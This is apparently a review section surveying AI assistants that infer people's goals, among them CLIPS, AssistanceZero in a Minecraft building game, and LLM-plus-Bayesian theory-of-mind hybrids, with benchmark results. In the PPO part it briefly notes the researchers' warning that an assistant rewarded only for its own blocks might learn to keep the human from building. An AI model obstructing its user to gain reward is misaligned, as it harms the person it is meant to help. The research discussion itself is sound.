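CLIPS chooses actions using Q_MDP, which averages the value of each action over the possible goals but never accepts a lower average value to gain information. This step takes little computation because the assistant needs only the values it has already computed for inference.

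In one problem, the person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two red doors. The person most likely wants the blue gem, and the green gem is the next most likely goal. One door gives the quickest route to the blue gem but would put the green gem out of reach. The other leads to both gems, and CLIPS unlocks that one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tried a version that picks one goal at random, in proportion to its probability, and follows the plan for that goal. This version unlocked the door that cuts off the green gem 66% of the time.

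### The experiments

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the gridworld, each with four possible gems, and 25 for a household simulator, each with six or twelve possible tasks such as laying the table for three. They compared CLIPS with versions that used only the person's actions or only their words, and with a baseline that took instructions literally. In the gridworld, they also tested GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and asked 100 people to judge the goal and the best way to help.

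In the table, "right choices" is the proportion of the keys and doors an assistant chose that were the best options. Plan length is relative to CLIPS. The literal baseline is whichever of two versions had the higher proportion of right choices.

| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Right choices | Plan length, gridworld | Probability given to the true task | Plan length, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
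| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 90% | 1.26 | 0.37 | 1.33 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 43% | 1.68 | 0.25 | 1.30 |
| Literal | – | 65% | 1.55 | – | 1.48 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 39% | – | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 83% | – | – | – |

In the gridworld, pairs with CLIPS reached the goal 1.26 to 1.68 times faster than pairs with the other assistants. CLIPS's beliefs about the goal correlated with people's average judgments at 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a typical rater. Its choices of how to help correlated with people's average judgments at 0.96. This is strong evidence that CLIPS interprets the requests it was given much as people do.

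The GPT-4V result dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models. GPT-4V did hardly better than guessing among four gems, largely because it misread the picture. It referred to objects that weren't there and overlooked which doors blocked which gems. When someone asked for "the red key", it inferred that they wanted the red gem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected a language model to do much better with a written description of the map.

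### How much of the speed comes from the request

The main comparison disadvantages the actions-only assistant more than it appears to. In those runs, each assistant formed a belief from the first few actions and the request, then kept it fixed while it helped. This matches what the human raters saw, but a real assistant would keep updating its belief as it watched, and an appendix gives results for that case. All plan lengths are relative to CLIPS with a fixed belief.

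| Method | Gridworld, belief fixed | Gridworld, belief updated | Household, belief fixed | Household, belief updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| Actions only | 1.68 | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.03 |
| Words only | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

CLIPS loses most of its advantage over an assistant that ignores the request and uses only the person's actions. That assistant loses some time at first, then catches up as the person's movements reveal the goal. Its apparent lead over CLIPS in the households comes from a single run in which CLIPS and the simulated person got stuck reacting to each other. The request mainly lets CLIPS help correctly from the start, which is most valuable when early mistakes are serious, as when a key works only once.

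The assistants in these tests helped a simulated person, who followed a good joint plan until the assistant was clearly not cooperating and then continued alone. The 100 raters only watched and judged. The experiments show that CLIPS draws sensible conclusions in problems its designers wrote, but they don't show how well it would work with someone who changes their mind, gives a confusing order or is annoyed by its help.

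CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in one of the gridworld problems, where the person's actions were a poor way of reaching what they wanted. Because of Q_MDP, it then confidently did the wrong thing. (Whether people plan well enough for such models to be safe is a larger question.)

### What CLIPS leaves unsolved

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name two main limits of CLIPS. The first is that it checks every goal on its list and every possible command. A plan with six actions worth mentioning yields up to 41 commands of one to three actions, and a plan with thirty yields up to 4,525. The language model must score the person's words against each command. They suggest instead using a particle filter to propose a few likely goals and commands.

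The other limit is that CLIPS never asks a question. When it can't tell which of two tasks a person wants, it picks the action with the best average value across both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose planning over beliefs as a remedy, but this would bring back the computation that Q_MDP avoids.

The assistant also depends on design work for each environment. The designers supplied a symbolic description of the rules, decided which actions people would mention, and wrote either search shortcuts or the household formula. A new kitchen with the same rules would need little extra work, but a new kind of task would need a good deal.

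Given these limits, it is hard to say that CLIPS makes assistance games tractable in general. Its simplifications remove the nested reasoning and the planning over beliefs with little apparent loss in these problems, but they don't reduce the number of goals.

### Other assistants of this kind

Researchers tested goal inference with live users well before CLIPS. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) compared a robot that predicted people's goals by Bayesian inference with one that received the correct predictions. As its title indicates, inferring the goal improved both performance and people's opinion of the robot.

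In a live test by Puig and colleagues, people did household tasks alone or with one of three assistants, in a total of 40 trials. The full version of the assistant helped people about as much as it had helped a simulated partner, with no significant difference. The study could have missed a moderate difference with so few trials, but it is some evidence that results with simulated people can carry over to real people.

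The largest live test used a much simpler method. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), 279 people walked to one of four stations while an assistant worked out which tool to bring. Whenever someone moved away from a station, the assistant multiplied that station's probability by 0.05, and it committed to a station once its probability exceeded 0.95. Two steps that each moved away from the other three stations were enough to reach that threshold. Some participants could see which stations the assistant still considered possible. They finished no faster than the rest, but they described more deliberate attempts to influence it, such as trying to "coax" it towards the right toolbox. The study did not compare the assistant with one that made no inferences, so it doesn't show how much the inference helped.

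Some newer systems try to learn the goal more actively than CLIPS does. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) steers a cooking task towards points where the next step differs between recipes, so that the person's choice reveals the goal. It identified goals earlier than two other methods. BALI, the cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, asks the person questions. When it had no list of recipes, asking two questions per meal raised the share of steps at which its best guess was right from 58% to 75%. This suggests that CLIPS could infer goals more accurately if it asked questions, although the simulated cooks always had a clear answer ready.

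Other systems keep Bayes' rule but replace the planner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) studies a building game in which a person and a robot each see a different side of the target structure. Working out the best action for every side the person might have seen would take too long, so one call to a language model predicts what someone with each possible target would do, and another compares the predictions with what the person did. Ordinary code then checks that the robot's next move is physically possible. Five graduate students needed fewer steps with this robot than with a version that made no inferences about their target, and they trusted it more. Five people are too few to tell how large the benefit is.

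The joystick assistant built by Fu and colleagues helps only when it assigns one goal a probability above 0.8, and then it contributes only a tenth of the arm's motion. Another system in the same study took over completely once it had selected a goal, and users complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses. Part of the popularity of Fu and colleagues' assistant may therefore come from how little it intervenes rather than from better inference.

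| Assistant | Possible goals | What a goal is checked against | Live users |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues) | 4 gems, or 6 to 12 tasks | Joint plans and the person's words | None |
| Puig and colleagues | 661 | Predicted plans | 10 |
| Amitai and colleagues | 4 | Direction of movement | 279 |
| BALI | Open-ended, tested on 30 recipes | A language model's judgment | 3 trials |
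| Mangalindan and colleagues | Possible views of a structure | Actions predicted by a language model | 5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Open-ended | Direction of joystick movements | 12 |

None of these systems combines open-ended goals, a planning-based human model, and a test with live users. The two with open-ended goals no longer use a planner to infer what a person wants, so they lose most of the cognitive theory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' Block Words program proposes its own goals and keeps the planner, but it only observes people and doesn't assist them. Combining it with an assistant like CLIPS seems the obvious next experiment.

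## Can a large assistance game be solved without a cognitive model?

Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant that helps live users in a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network trained on millions of steps of simulated play guesses the user's goal, so the assistant doesn't have to work out how a person with each goal would plan. The researchers still needed a human model to act as the assistant's partner during training, but the finished assistant does not use it.

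### The Minecraft game

In the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. Each cell holds one of ten types of block, including air. Only the person can see the plan of the house. At each step, a player can wait, move one cell, place a block or break one. Placing a block means choosing a cell and a type, so there are over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment. An episode can last 1,500 steps.

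The reward depends on how many blocks the players still have to place or break to finish the house. An action that reduces this number by one earns 1, and an action that increases it by one loses 1.

The plans come from houses that people built in Minecraft for an earlier study. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of them to fit the grid and kept a separate set for testing. Houses have floors, walls and roofs, so a few blocks can reveal a lot about the rest, though decorations are much harder to guess. Some kinds of help require very little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out the foundation once the person has outlined it.

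### Why ordinary reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO lets a neural network act, then raises the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. The assistant easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. But when it couldn't see the plan and a simulated human was building too, it contributed nothing. The human placed or broke 203 blocks on average, compared with 200 when working alone.

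If a correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, placing a block that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. The assistant gains 0.2 points per block when p = 0.6 but loses 0.8 when p = 0.1. An untrained assistant is wrong most of the time, so the clearest thing it can learn early in training is to stop building. The reward is also very noisy, because it includes the human's successes and mistakes and because even a sensible guess about a hidden plan is often wrong.

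Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of changes to PPO. The best version built 7% of the house and saved the human nine actions. It had no memory of earlier steps, got extra training in choosing the right type of block, and received reward only for its own blocks. They warn that the last change could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by keeping the human from building.

Giving the PPO network the extra task of predicting the house did not help either. This suggests that the assistant also needs a way to use its predictions when choosing what to do.

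### Predicting and planning separately

The method that worked, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero combines a neural network with tree search, which simulates possible continuations before choosing a move. This requires knowing what position follows each move and who has won at the end. An assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor whether a block is right, because both depend on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore learns to predict them. It keeps a memory of the game so far and has four outputs:

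| Output | What it estimates | What training compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which assistant actions are promising | The actions favoured by the tree search |
| Value | Total future reward | The reward that followed |
| Goal | Which type of block belongs in each cell | The true plan of the house |
| Human action | What the human will do next | What the simulated human did |

Each simulation in the tree search works like this:

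1. Choose an assistant action, favouring those that have done well in earlier simulations and those that the policy output recommends but the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw a human action at random, using the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the new state and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. Continue from there, with predictions that take the imagined actions into account, until the search reaches a situation it has not yet visited.
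5. Add the network's estimate of the future reward from that situation, and update the averages for the actions that led there.

During training, the assistant runs a search of 100 simulations at each step, then favours the actions that the search tried most often. Because 100 simulations are too few to try each of the 20,000 actions, the search relies heavily on the policy output. The search also chooses a general type of action, such as placing a block, before choosing the details.

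The fourth step avoids the main flaw of Q_MDP, which values each action as if the goal were about to be revealed. A simulated human action changes the simulated belief only as much as the network has learned to predict. The search can therefore account for the small amount that waiting one more step usually reveals about the goal, though with so few simulations it probably doesn't look very far ahead.

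The network learns to approximate Bayesian inference without explicitly applying Bayes' rule or comparing hypotheses one by one. During training, the goal output incurs a penalty of −log p for each cell, where p is the probability it gave to the correct block. On average, this penalty is lowest when the output matches the probability that Bayes' rule would give for the training houses and the simulated human. But training needs the correct answer for every example, which is easy to provide in a simulation.

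The network tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so the researchers added a penalty for departing from its earlier predictions. Without the penalty, the assistant built 18% of the house instead of 25%, though each figure has a margin of error of about five points. An assistant without memory contributed nothing.

### A separate belief for each cell

The goal output gives ten probabilities for each of 1,100 cells, so it has 11,000 numbers instead of one for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ hypotheses. Like any factored belief, it loses information about how its parts depend on each other. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all wood, each wall cell gets a 50% chance of being stone, but the output doesn't include the fact that the cells must match.

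This does little harm in Minecraft because the reward is a sum over blocks. Whether a stone block is right for a cell depends only on that cell, so the assistant can calculate the expected reward of placing it from that cell's ten probabilities. The network can also still account for connections between cells when it updates on new evidence. When the person places one stone block, for example, it can raise the probability of stone for the whole wall.

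The loss would matter more in a task where the value of one part depends on another. For example, a program that combines halves of two good designs may not run. The assistant also could not reliably use these probabilities to show the user a complete guess, because choosing the most likely block for each cell can produce a house that was never a real possibility.

AssistanceZero also splits the reward into a part for the human's action and a part for the assistant's. It evaluates a block the human places using its belief after that action, because a person who places stone probably knows that stone belongs there. It evaluates its own blocks using its belief before the human's latest action, which is valid because, as with CLIPS, the assistant's own actions are no evidence about the goal. Splitting the reward this way leaves the estimate the same on average but makes it vary less between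 simulations.

### Results with simulated humans

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses outside the training set, using a simulated human trained to imitate recordings of real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard version | 72% | 203 | 0% |
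| PPO, best version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| AssistanceZero without search | 80% | 158 | 27% |

With AssistanceZero, the human took 21% fewer actions than when working alone, and the pair finished more of the house.

The last row shows what happens when the trained assistant acts on the network's policy output alone. It does just as well, because the policy output learned during training to recommend what the search would have chosen. Nearly all of the computation therefore takes place before the assistant meets a user. Training ran for 500 rounds of 64 steps in 256 parallel games, or about 8.2 million steps. At 100 simulations per step, this comes to over 800 million simulations. (The tests with search used only 20 simulations per step, about as many as an older graphics card can run in real time, so a much longer search might still help.)

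The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. They tested the assistants with a simulated human that combined imitation with planning, chosen from eight human models. The "pretrained" assistant learned to predict a simulated builder's next action from 10,000 episodes in which the plan was hidden. Like code autocomplete, it acts when it is confident about what the human will do next. The "fine-tuned" assistant started from the pretrained one and then learned to imitate an expert human assistant.

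| Assistant | House completed | Blocks placed or broken by the human | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Pretrained | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| Fine-tuned | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

The fine-tuned assistant had only nine recordings of the expert to learn from, although the researchers tuned it over 540 combinations of settings. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well imitation would work with plenty of data. It also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that assistance games are supposed to improve on. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that people would struggle to judge single actions in this game, since more than half of an assistant's actions are movements.

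### Results with people

Sixteen people then each practised building a house in Minecraft and built it four more times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. The order varied between people, and nobody knew which assistant they had. Each person saw the plan as a transparent blueprint, which the assistants could not see.

On a five-point scale, people rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. This is good evidence that training with a simulated human can produce an assistant that is useful to real people, which the tests of CLIPS did not show. But the study was small, and because of the blueprint, every user knew exactly what they wanted from the start.

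Participants were particularly impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one video on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the assistant has built the walls one block too high. The person breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps remove the rest. In another, the person starts a roof, and the assistant continues it while the person works elsewhere.

Nobody programmed these behaviours, and some of them look like the pragmatic reasoning in cognitive models. But the network may have learned something simpler, for instance that a person who breaks one block in the top row usually breaks the others too. The study was not designed to distinguish these explanations.

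### What made this game tractable

AssistanceZero shows that a huge number of possible goals doesn't by itself make an assistance game intractable in practice. As with the entropy bound for helper-action MDPs, the predictability of people's goals matters more. But several features of the Minecraft game made it easier than many situations in which people want help.

The training and test houses came from the same collection, so the network could learn in advance what people tend to build. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test it on other structures, such as bridges. A Bayesian assistant with a poor prior would also struggle with a bridge, but its designers could change the prior without retraining a network.

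The researchers also wrote their own version of the game, which runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. Few real users would train an initially incompetent assistant for 8.2 million steps, so the method needs both a fast simulator and a simulated human who behaves sensibly. Either could be hard to get for a kitchen or an office.

The reward also made learning easier. The players get feedback on every block and can undo a wrong one by breaking it, so even a good assistant's occasional wrong guesses do little harm. In the gem puzzles, each key can be used only once, so one confident mistake can make the goal unreachable.

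Neither method is clearly less work to set up in a new domain. CLIPS needs a symbolic description of the rules and a list of goals, but no training. AssistanceZero needs a simulator, a large set of example goals and recordings of people at work. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with an assistant based on inverse planning, so there is no direct evidence on which would do better in the same game.

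### Follow-up work and criticism

No independent group appears to have replicated these results. The closest attempt is a public demonstration by Gensyn, a company that develops ways to train models across many people's computers. *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a Minecraft assistant with the same basic design, retrained on a recording of the user after each episode. The announcement includes no measurements of how much the assistant helped, and *BlockAssist (Paused)* reports that Gensyn no longer maintains the assistant. Gensyn also discontinued a version for programming exercises. According to *CodeAssist (Paused)*, that model gradually learned to write code like its user, which makes it more like the imitation-trained assistants than like AssistanceZero.

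The main criticism is that the method can handle only some kinds of goals. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues argue that existing ways of solving assistance games, including this one, can't be applied when people express their goals in ordinary language. AssistanceZero's goal output has a fixed place for every cell of the grid, and a goal like "something nice for dinner" has no obvious equivalent. The Minecraft blueprint is also fixed, which rules out the changing goals that Ma and colleagues want assistants to handle. However, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in a similar way.

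AssistanceZero also has no guarantee of how close it comes to the best possible assistant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who share a co-author with the Minecraft paper, describe the method as working well in practice and look for algorithms with provable guarantees. In their repeated game, each player makes one move per round, and even 20 goals and five actions per player allow about 3 × 10¹⁷ pairs of policies. Their algorithm avoids searching through them all by using diminishing returns. Adding another useful combination of a human action and an assistant's reply helps less when the players already have many, and fast methods exist for problems with this property.

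These algorithms don't need a cognitive model because they prescribe the human's behaviour as well as the assistant's. The human has to follow a mathematical procedure that accounts for all their past goals, which real users won't do. The assistant must also see the reward after every round. Even then, learning can be slow. Halving the guaranteed average shortfall takes about 16 times as many rounds, or about four times as many if the players agree in advance on a code that links human actions to assistant policies.

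Another approach avoids inferring the goal. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", meaning how much the user's next actions influence what happens later. Typing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should write that code and stop where the programmer has a choice to make.

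To train the assistant, the researchers cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the following text was. The assistant learned to write the longest continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.25 and the next five words have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first four have a combined probability of 0.58, but adding the fifth lowers it to 0.17, so the assistant writes only the first four.

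In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted less of the code they had accepted. These results are encouraging, but an assistant that stops at every important choice can't help people make those choices. In the gem puzzle, it might open a door that everyone needs to pass through, but it would not fetch the red key until the person's goal was obvious. The language model's predictions also depend on what the programmer has already written, so they implicitly include an estimate of the goal.

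The pretrained assistant in Minecraft followed a similar rule, acting only when it could predict the human's next action, and it built 2% of the house. Code may suit this approach better because people write much of it in order, from left to right. A builder can place the blocks of a wall in almost any order, so the next action can be hard to predict even when it's obvious how the finished wall will look.

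## Do large language models replace the cognitive models or complete them?

A language model that can predict a programmer's next line must have learned something about what programmers want. These models are trained on descriptions of people pursuing almost every ordinary goal, so a capable one may be able to infer what a user wants without explicit inverse planning. If so, designers of assistants could drop the cognitive models.

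The other view is that language models supply what inverse planning lacked. *CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026) says that earlier Bayesian methods share the limitation of relying on hand-written lists of goals and hand-written rules for how actions change the world. A language model can propose goals that nobody listed and, as in CLIPS, estimate how likely a person is to phrase a request in a certain way. On this view, combining such estimates coherently still requires Bayes' rule and a planner. Several groups have built hybrids of this kind, which differ mainly in how much they leave to the language model.

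### Doing the arithmetic separately

The simplest hybrid comes from Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*. Their test is a variation on Baker's story about the food trucks. A person can see from the start that a Chinese restaurant is open. They walk away from it to a room from which the Japanese restaurant is visible, find it closed, and go back to eat Chinese food. The program works as follows:

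1. GPT-4o writes a list of 20 hypotheses about the person's tastes.
2. At each step, GPT-4o considers what the person can see and estimates how likely each possible move is under each hypothesis.
3. When the person moves, ordinary code updates the beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Each hypothesis started at 5%. By the end, the hybrid gave 48.4% to the right one, that the person likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly for the probabilities, it gave this hypothesis only 1.2%. Asking it to reason step by step raised that to 11.9%. Two more elaborate prompting methods assigned increasing probability to a preference for Chinese food, which the person ended up eating.

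Doing the arithmetic separately can help. Suppose a person who prefers Japanese food would leave the Chinese restaurant with probability 0.8, and one who prefers Chinese food would leave with probability 0.1. Seeing the person leave then multiplies the odds of "Japanese" over "Chinese" by eight. If the Japanese restaurant turns out to be closed, a person with either preference would eat Chinese food, so this final step hardly changes the odds. The code keeps the factor of eight, whereas a language model that reads the whole story at once may give too much weight to the ending.

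### Deciding what to model

Someone's behaviour may depend on a goal, a false belief or both, and each additional variable takes more computation. *AutoToM* automates the choice of variables. Given a story and a question about a character, it does the following:

1. A language model extracts the visible facts, actions and statements.
2. It proposes the fewest mental variables that might answer the question, considering only the latest step of the story.
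3. It suggests values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program uses these to calculate a probability for each answer.
4. The program scores the result. If the score is too low, it adds a variable, such as a belief or a goal, or includes an earlier step, and calculates again.

The score is minus the entropy of the answer, minus a small penalty for each mental variable. In one of *AutoToM*'s examples, a florist arranges roses without knowing that a monkey has damaged them, and the question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model leaves out her action and gives each answer a probability of 50%. The entropy is 0.693 and the penalty is 0.04, making the score −0.733. This is below the threshold of −0.693, so the program adds her action and her goal. Using these roses for a customer's bouquet makes sense if she thinks they are fresh.

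With the same penalty, a first answer of about 64% either way would have been enough to stop the search. The score measures confidence, not accuracy, so a confidently wrong model also stops the search.

The first version of *AutoToM* used GPT-4o and averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. A version with hand-specified variables did slightly better, at 82.7%. *AutoToM*'s gain over GPT-4o alone was small for short stories like the florist's (86.9% against 82.4%) and large for long searches of an apartment (75.5% against 44.0%), where many separate actions provide evidence.

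### Learning how people act

The apartment benchmark, MMToM-QA, has 600 questions about what a simulated character believes or wants. BIP-ALM, an earlier hybrid that uses a small language model trained to predict the character's actions, scored 76.7% on it. According to *Who Knows What* (2026), BIP-ALM needs hand-specified variables and assumes that goals and beliefs are about the locations of household objects.

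Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, raised the score to 81.3%, a gain of 4.6 percentage points. People scored 93.0%. The researchers wanted to use the broad knowledge of a large language model without having to train it. They trained a small model on 1,000 simulated videos and used the change in its predictions to correct the large one:

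P(action) ∝ P_large(action) × P_small, trained(action) / P_small, untrained(action)

Suppose a character is looking for wine, and the large model assigns equal probabilities to opening the fridge and opening the cabinet. If training tripled the small model's probability for the cabinet and left its probability for the fridge unchanged, the corrected odds are three to one for the cabinet. The program calculates such probabilities for each action under two hypotheses about the character. For each hypothesis, it multiplies them across the video, together with the probabilities of the belief changes, and it picks the hypothesis with the higher product.

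| Language model that scores the actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, untrained for the task | 65.2% |
| 405 billion parameters, untrained for the task | 69.4% |
| 8 billion parameters, trained | 75.7% |
| 405 billion parameters, corrected by a small trained model | 81.3% |

Making the model fifty times larger added about four points, while training the small one added more than ten. General knowledge about kitchens was therefore less useful than knowing how this particular character behaves. In inverse planning, that knowledge of behavior is the human model, although here the "human" was a program, and the training and test videos came from the same simulator.

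The training also complicates the comparison with plain language models, which had no practice with the simulator. Given only written descriptions, the hybrid scored 77.8%, DeepSeek-R1 61.5% and o3-mini 55.6%. But the hybrid's accuracy stayed at about 80% in new settings such as a medieval castle and outer space, so it had learned more than the details of one apartment.

### Writing the model and leaving inference to a planner

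In all of these hybrids, a language model judges how likely an action is. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, gave that job back to a planner. Their system, LIRAS, uses a small language model that accepts images, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to set up the problem:

1. It turns a written description of the situation into a formal set of rules, such as "a key opens one door of the same colour".
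2. It writes a description of the agent, including the possible goals and what the agent can see.
3. It converts each image into symbols, one square of the grid at a time.

An extended version of SIPS then plans for each hypothesis and applies Bayes' rule. If the generated code doesn't run, the language model tries again.

Ying and colleagues compared the system's answers with people's average judgments, and the table gives the correlations. The tests included the food trucks, an astronaut crossing different kinds of terrain, and several versions of the puzzles with keys and gems. In the column "No Bayesian engine", Gemini received the same formal model but had to estimate the answers itself.

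| Judgment | Gemini 2.0 Flash | OpenAI o3 | No Bayesian engine | Full LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.01 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Astronaut, value of packages | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| Astronaut, difficulty of terrain | 0.02 | 0.80 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Gems, standard rules | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Gems, two keys per door | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
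| Gems, reusable keys | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Gems, keys open another colour | 0.12 | 0.79 | −0.11 | 0.74 |
| Gems, player with an assistant | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The hybrid did much worse in every test without the Bayesian engine, so a good description of the problem wasn't enough for Gemini to solve it. A stronger language model might have succeeded, but Ying and colleagues did not try this with o3.

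The reasoning model o3 did about as well as LIRAS on most of the gem puzzles, but not on the version with reusable keys. In one of those puzzles, a person walks to a distant blue key. If each key worked only once, this would suggest that they want gem B, because closer keys would be enough to get the other gems. But the keys are reusable, so the distant key also gives access to gem A, and people and LIRAS rated A and B about equally likely. The plain models, including o3, still favoured B.

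Ying and colleagues made the task easier by listing the possible actions in the instructions, although people can often infer those actions for themselves. LIRAS also works only on grids. The system is good evidence that a language model can write the symbolic description that CLIPS's designers had to supply, but a real kitchen would be much harder to describe.

### Stronger language models

The hybrids' lead has shrunk as plain models have improved. The first version of *AutoToM* was 17.5 points ahead of GPT-4o. According to a summary of the later version, *AutoToM* averages 82.4%, 8.5 points ahead of the reasoning model o3-mini at 73.9%. None of the comparisons above includes a frontier model from 2026.

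*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on their own. The models received the rules of a planning problem, a list of possible goals (about 14 on average) and some of the actions in a plan, then assigned each goal a probability. The paper compared the models with a symbolic method based on landmarks, which are actions that anyone with a given goal has to take. For example, picking up the red key is a landmark for the red gem if no other key opens the gem's door. The method favours the goal with the largest share of its landmarks already completed.

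| Share of actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 55.0% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% |

An answer counts as correct if the true goal is among those tied for first place, which favours models that name many goals. After 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS named 4.9 goals on average and the landmark method 1.3, so the scoring partly explains the language model's early lead. GPT-5.4 was also overconfident. After 30% of the actions, it had narrowed the list to two goals on average, but the true goal was one of them only 37% of the time. An assistant needs better probabilities to choose between helping now and waiting.

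Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small open model, did much better than GPT-5.4. One likely reason is how much each model reasoned before answering. GPT-OSS produced roughly 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced only about 1,200, not many more than GPT-4o. The prompt also asked for the probabilities before the explanation. The test therefore probably underestimates what GPT-5.4 can do. The result for GPT-OSS suggests that a language model can come close to a symbolic method when it reasons at length. However, GPT-OSS took about two minutes per problem on the researchers' own hardware, while the landmark method took two to four seconds. Where someone has already written down the rules, a planner may be worth keeping for its speed alone.

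Plain models have also become better at tracking beliefs. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports results on a test where a model scores on a scenario only if it answers every version of a question correctly. GPT-4 had the best score in 2023, at 12.3. Four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, scored above 60, compared with 87.5 for people.

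The case for the hybrids is therefore weaker than it was in early 2025, but the tests don't show that plain models have caught up everywhere. LIRAS had its largest lead over o3 on the value of the astronaut's packages, and also led clearly on the food trucks and the reusable keys. Newer models may have closed these gaps, but a hybrid could use those models too.

### Ambiguous requests

An assistant often can't infer the goal from the available evidence, however well it reasons. *CEMIR vs. FISER* points out that methods like CLIPS resolve ambiguity using only the actions and instructions they already have. A conversational assistant can ask the user what the goal is, but current language models are not very good at this.

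*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification. The stronger models were 10 to 15 points less accurate on ambiguous questions than on unambiguous ones. Giving the models relevant documents helped with both kinds of question but didn't close the gap, since the documents don't reveal what the user meant.

In *FinInteract* (2026), which tests models on questions about financial reports, the models did ask for clarification. But none of the 16 models found the intended answer more than 44% of the time, and 11 of them did no better when they could ask. When given the missing context at the start, every model tested this way scored 93–95%. The models could therefore do the financial work, but either failed to learn the user's intention from the conversation or failed to apply it. *FinInteract* favours the second explanation,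 because most models correctly identified the kind of ambiguity and forcing them to ask four rounds of questions lowered their accuracy.

In programming, a large part of the problem seems to be that models ask poor questions. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) found that even advanced models often failed to ask the important questions about unclear requirements. Models that reason at length wrote better code when the requirements were complete, but they did not ask much better questions.

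Asking more questions doesn't always help, since a user who gave complete instructions doesn't want to be interrupted. *Ambig-DS* (2026), a benchmark for data-science agents, therefore records how often an agent asks about both ambiguous and fully specified tasks. With the value-of-information calculation of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, an assistant asks only when the answer is worth the interruption.

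### Assistance games as a training method

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models on an assistance game, which would reward whole conversations instead of single answers. The players' actions are chat messages, and the state is the conversation so far. One round would go like this:

1. The program draws a written task from a large collection and gives it to a language model that plays the user. The assistant doesn't see it.
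2. The simulated user and the assistant exchange messages until the user ends the conversation.
3. Another language model, which has the task description, judges whether the assistant completed the task. Its verdict is the reward for the whole conversation.

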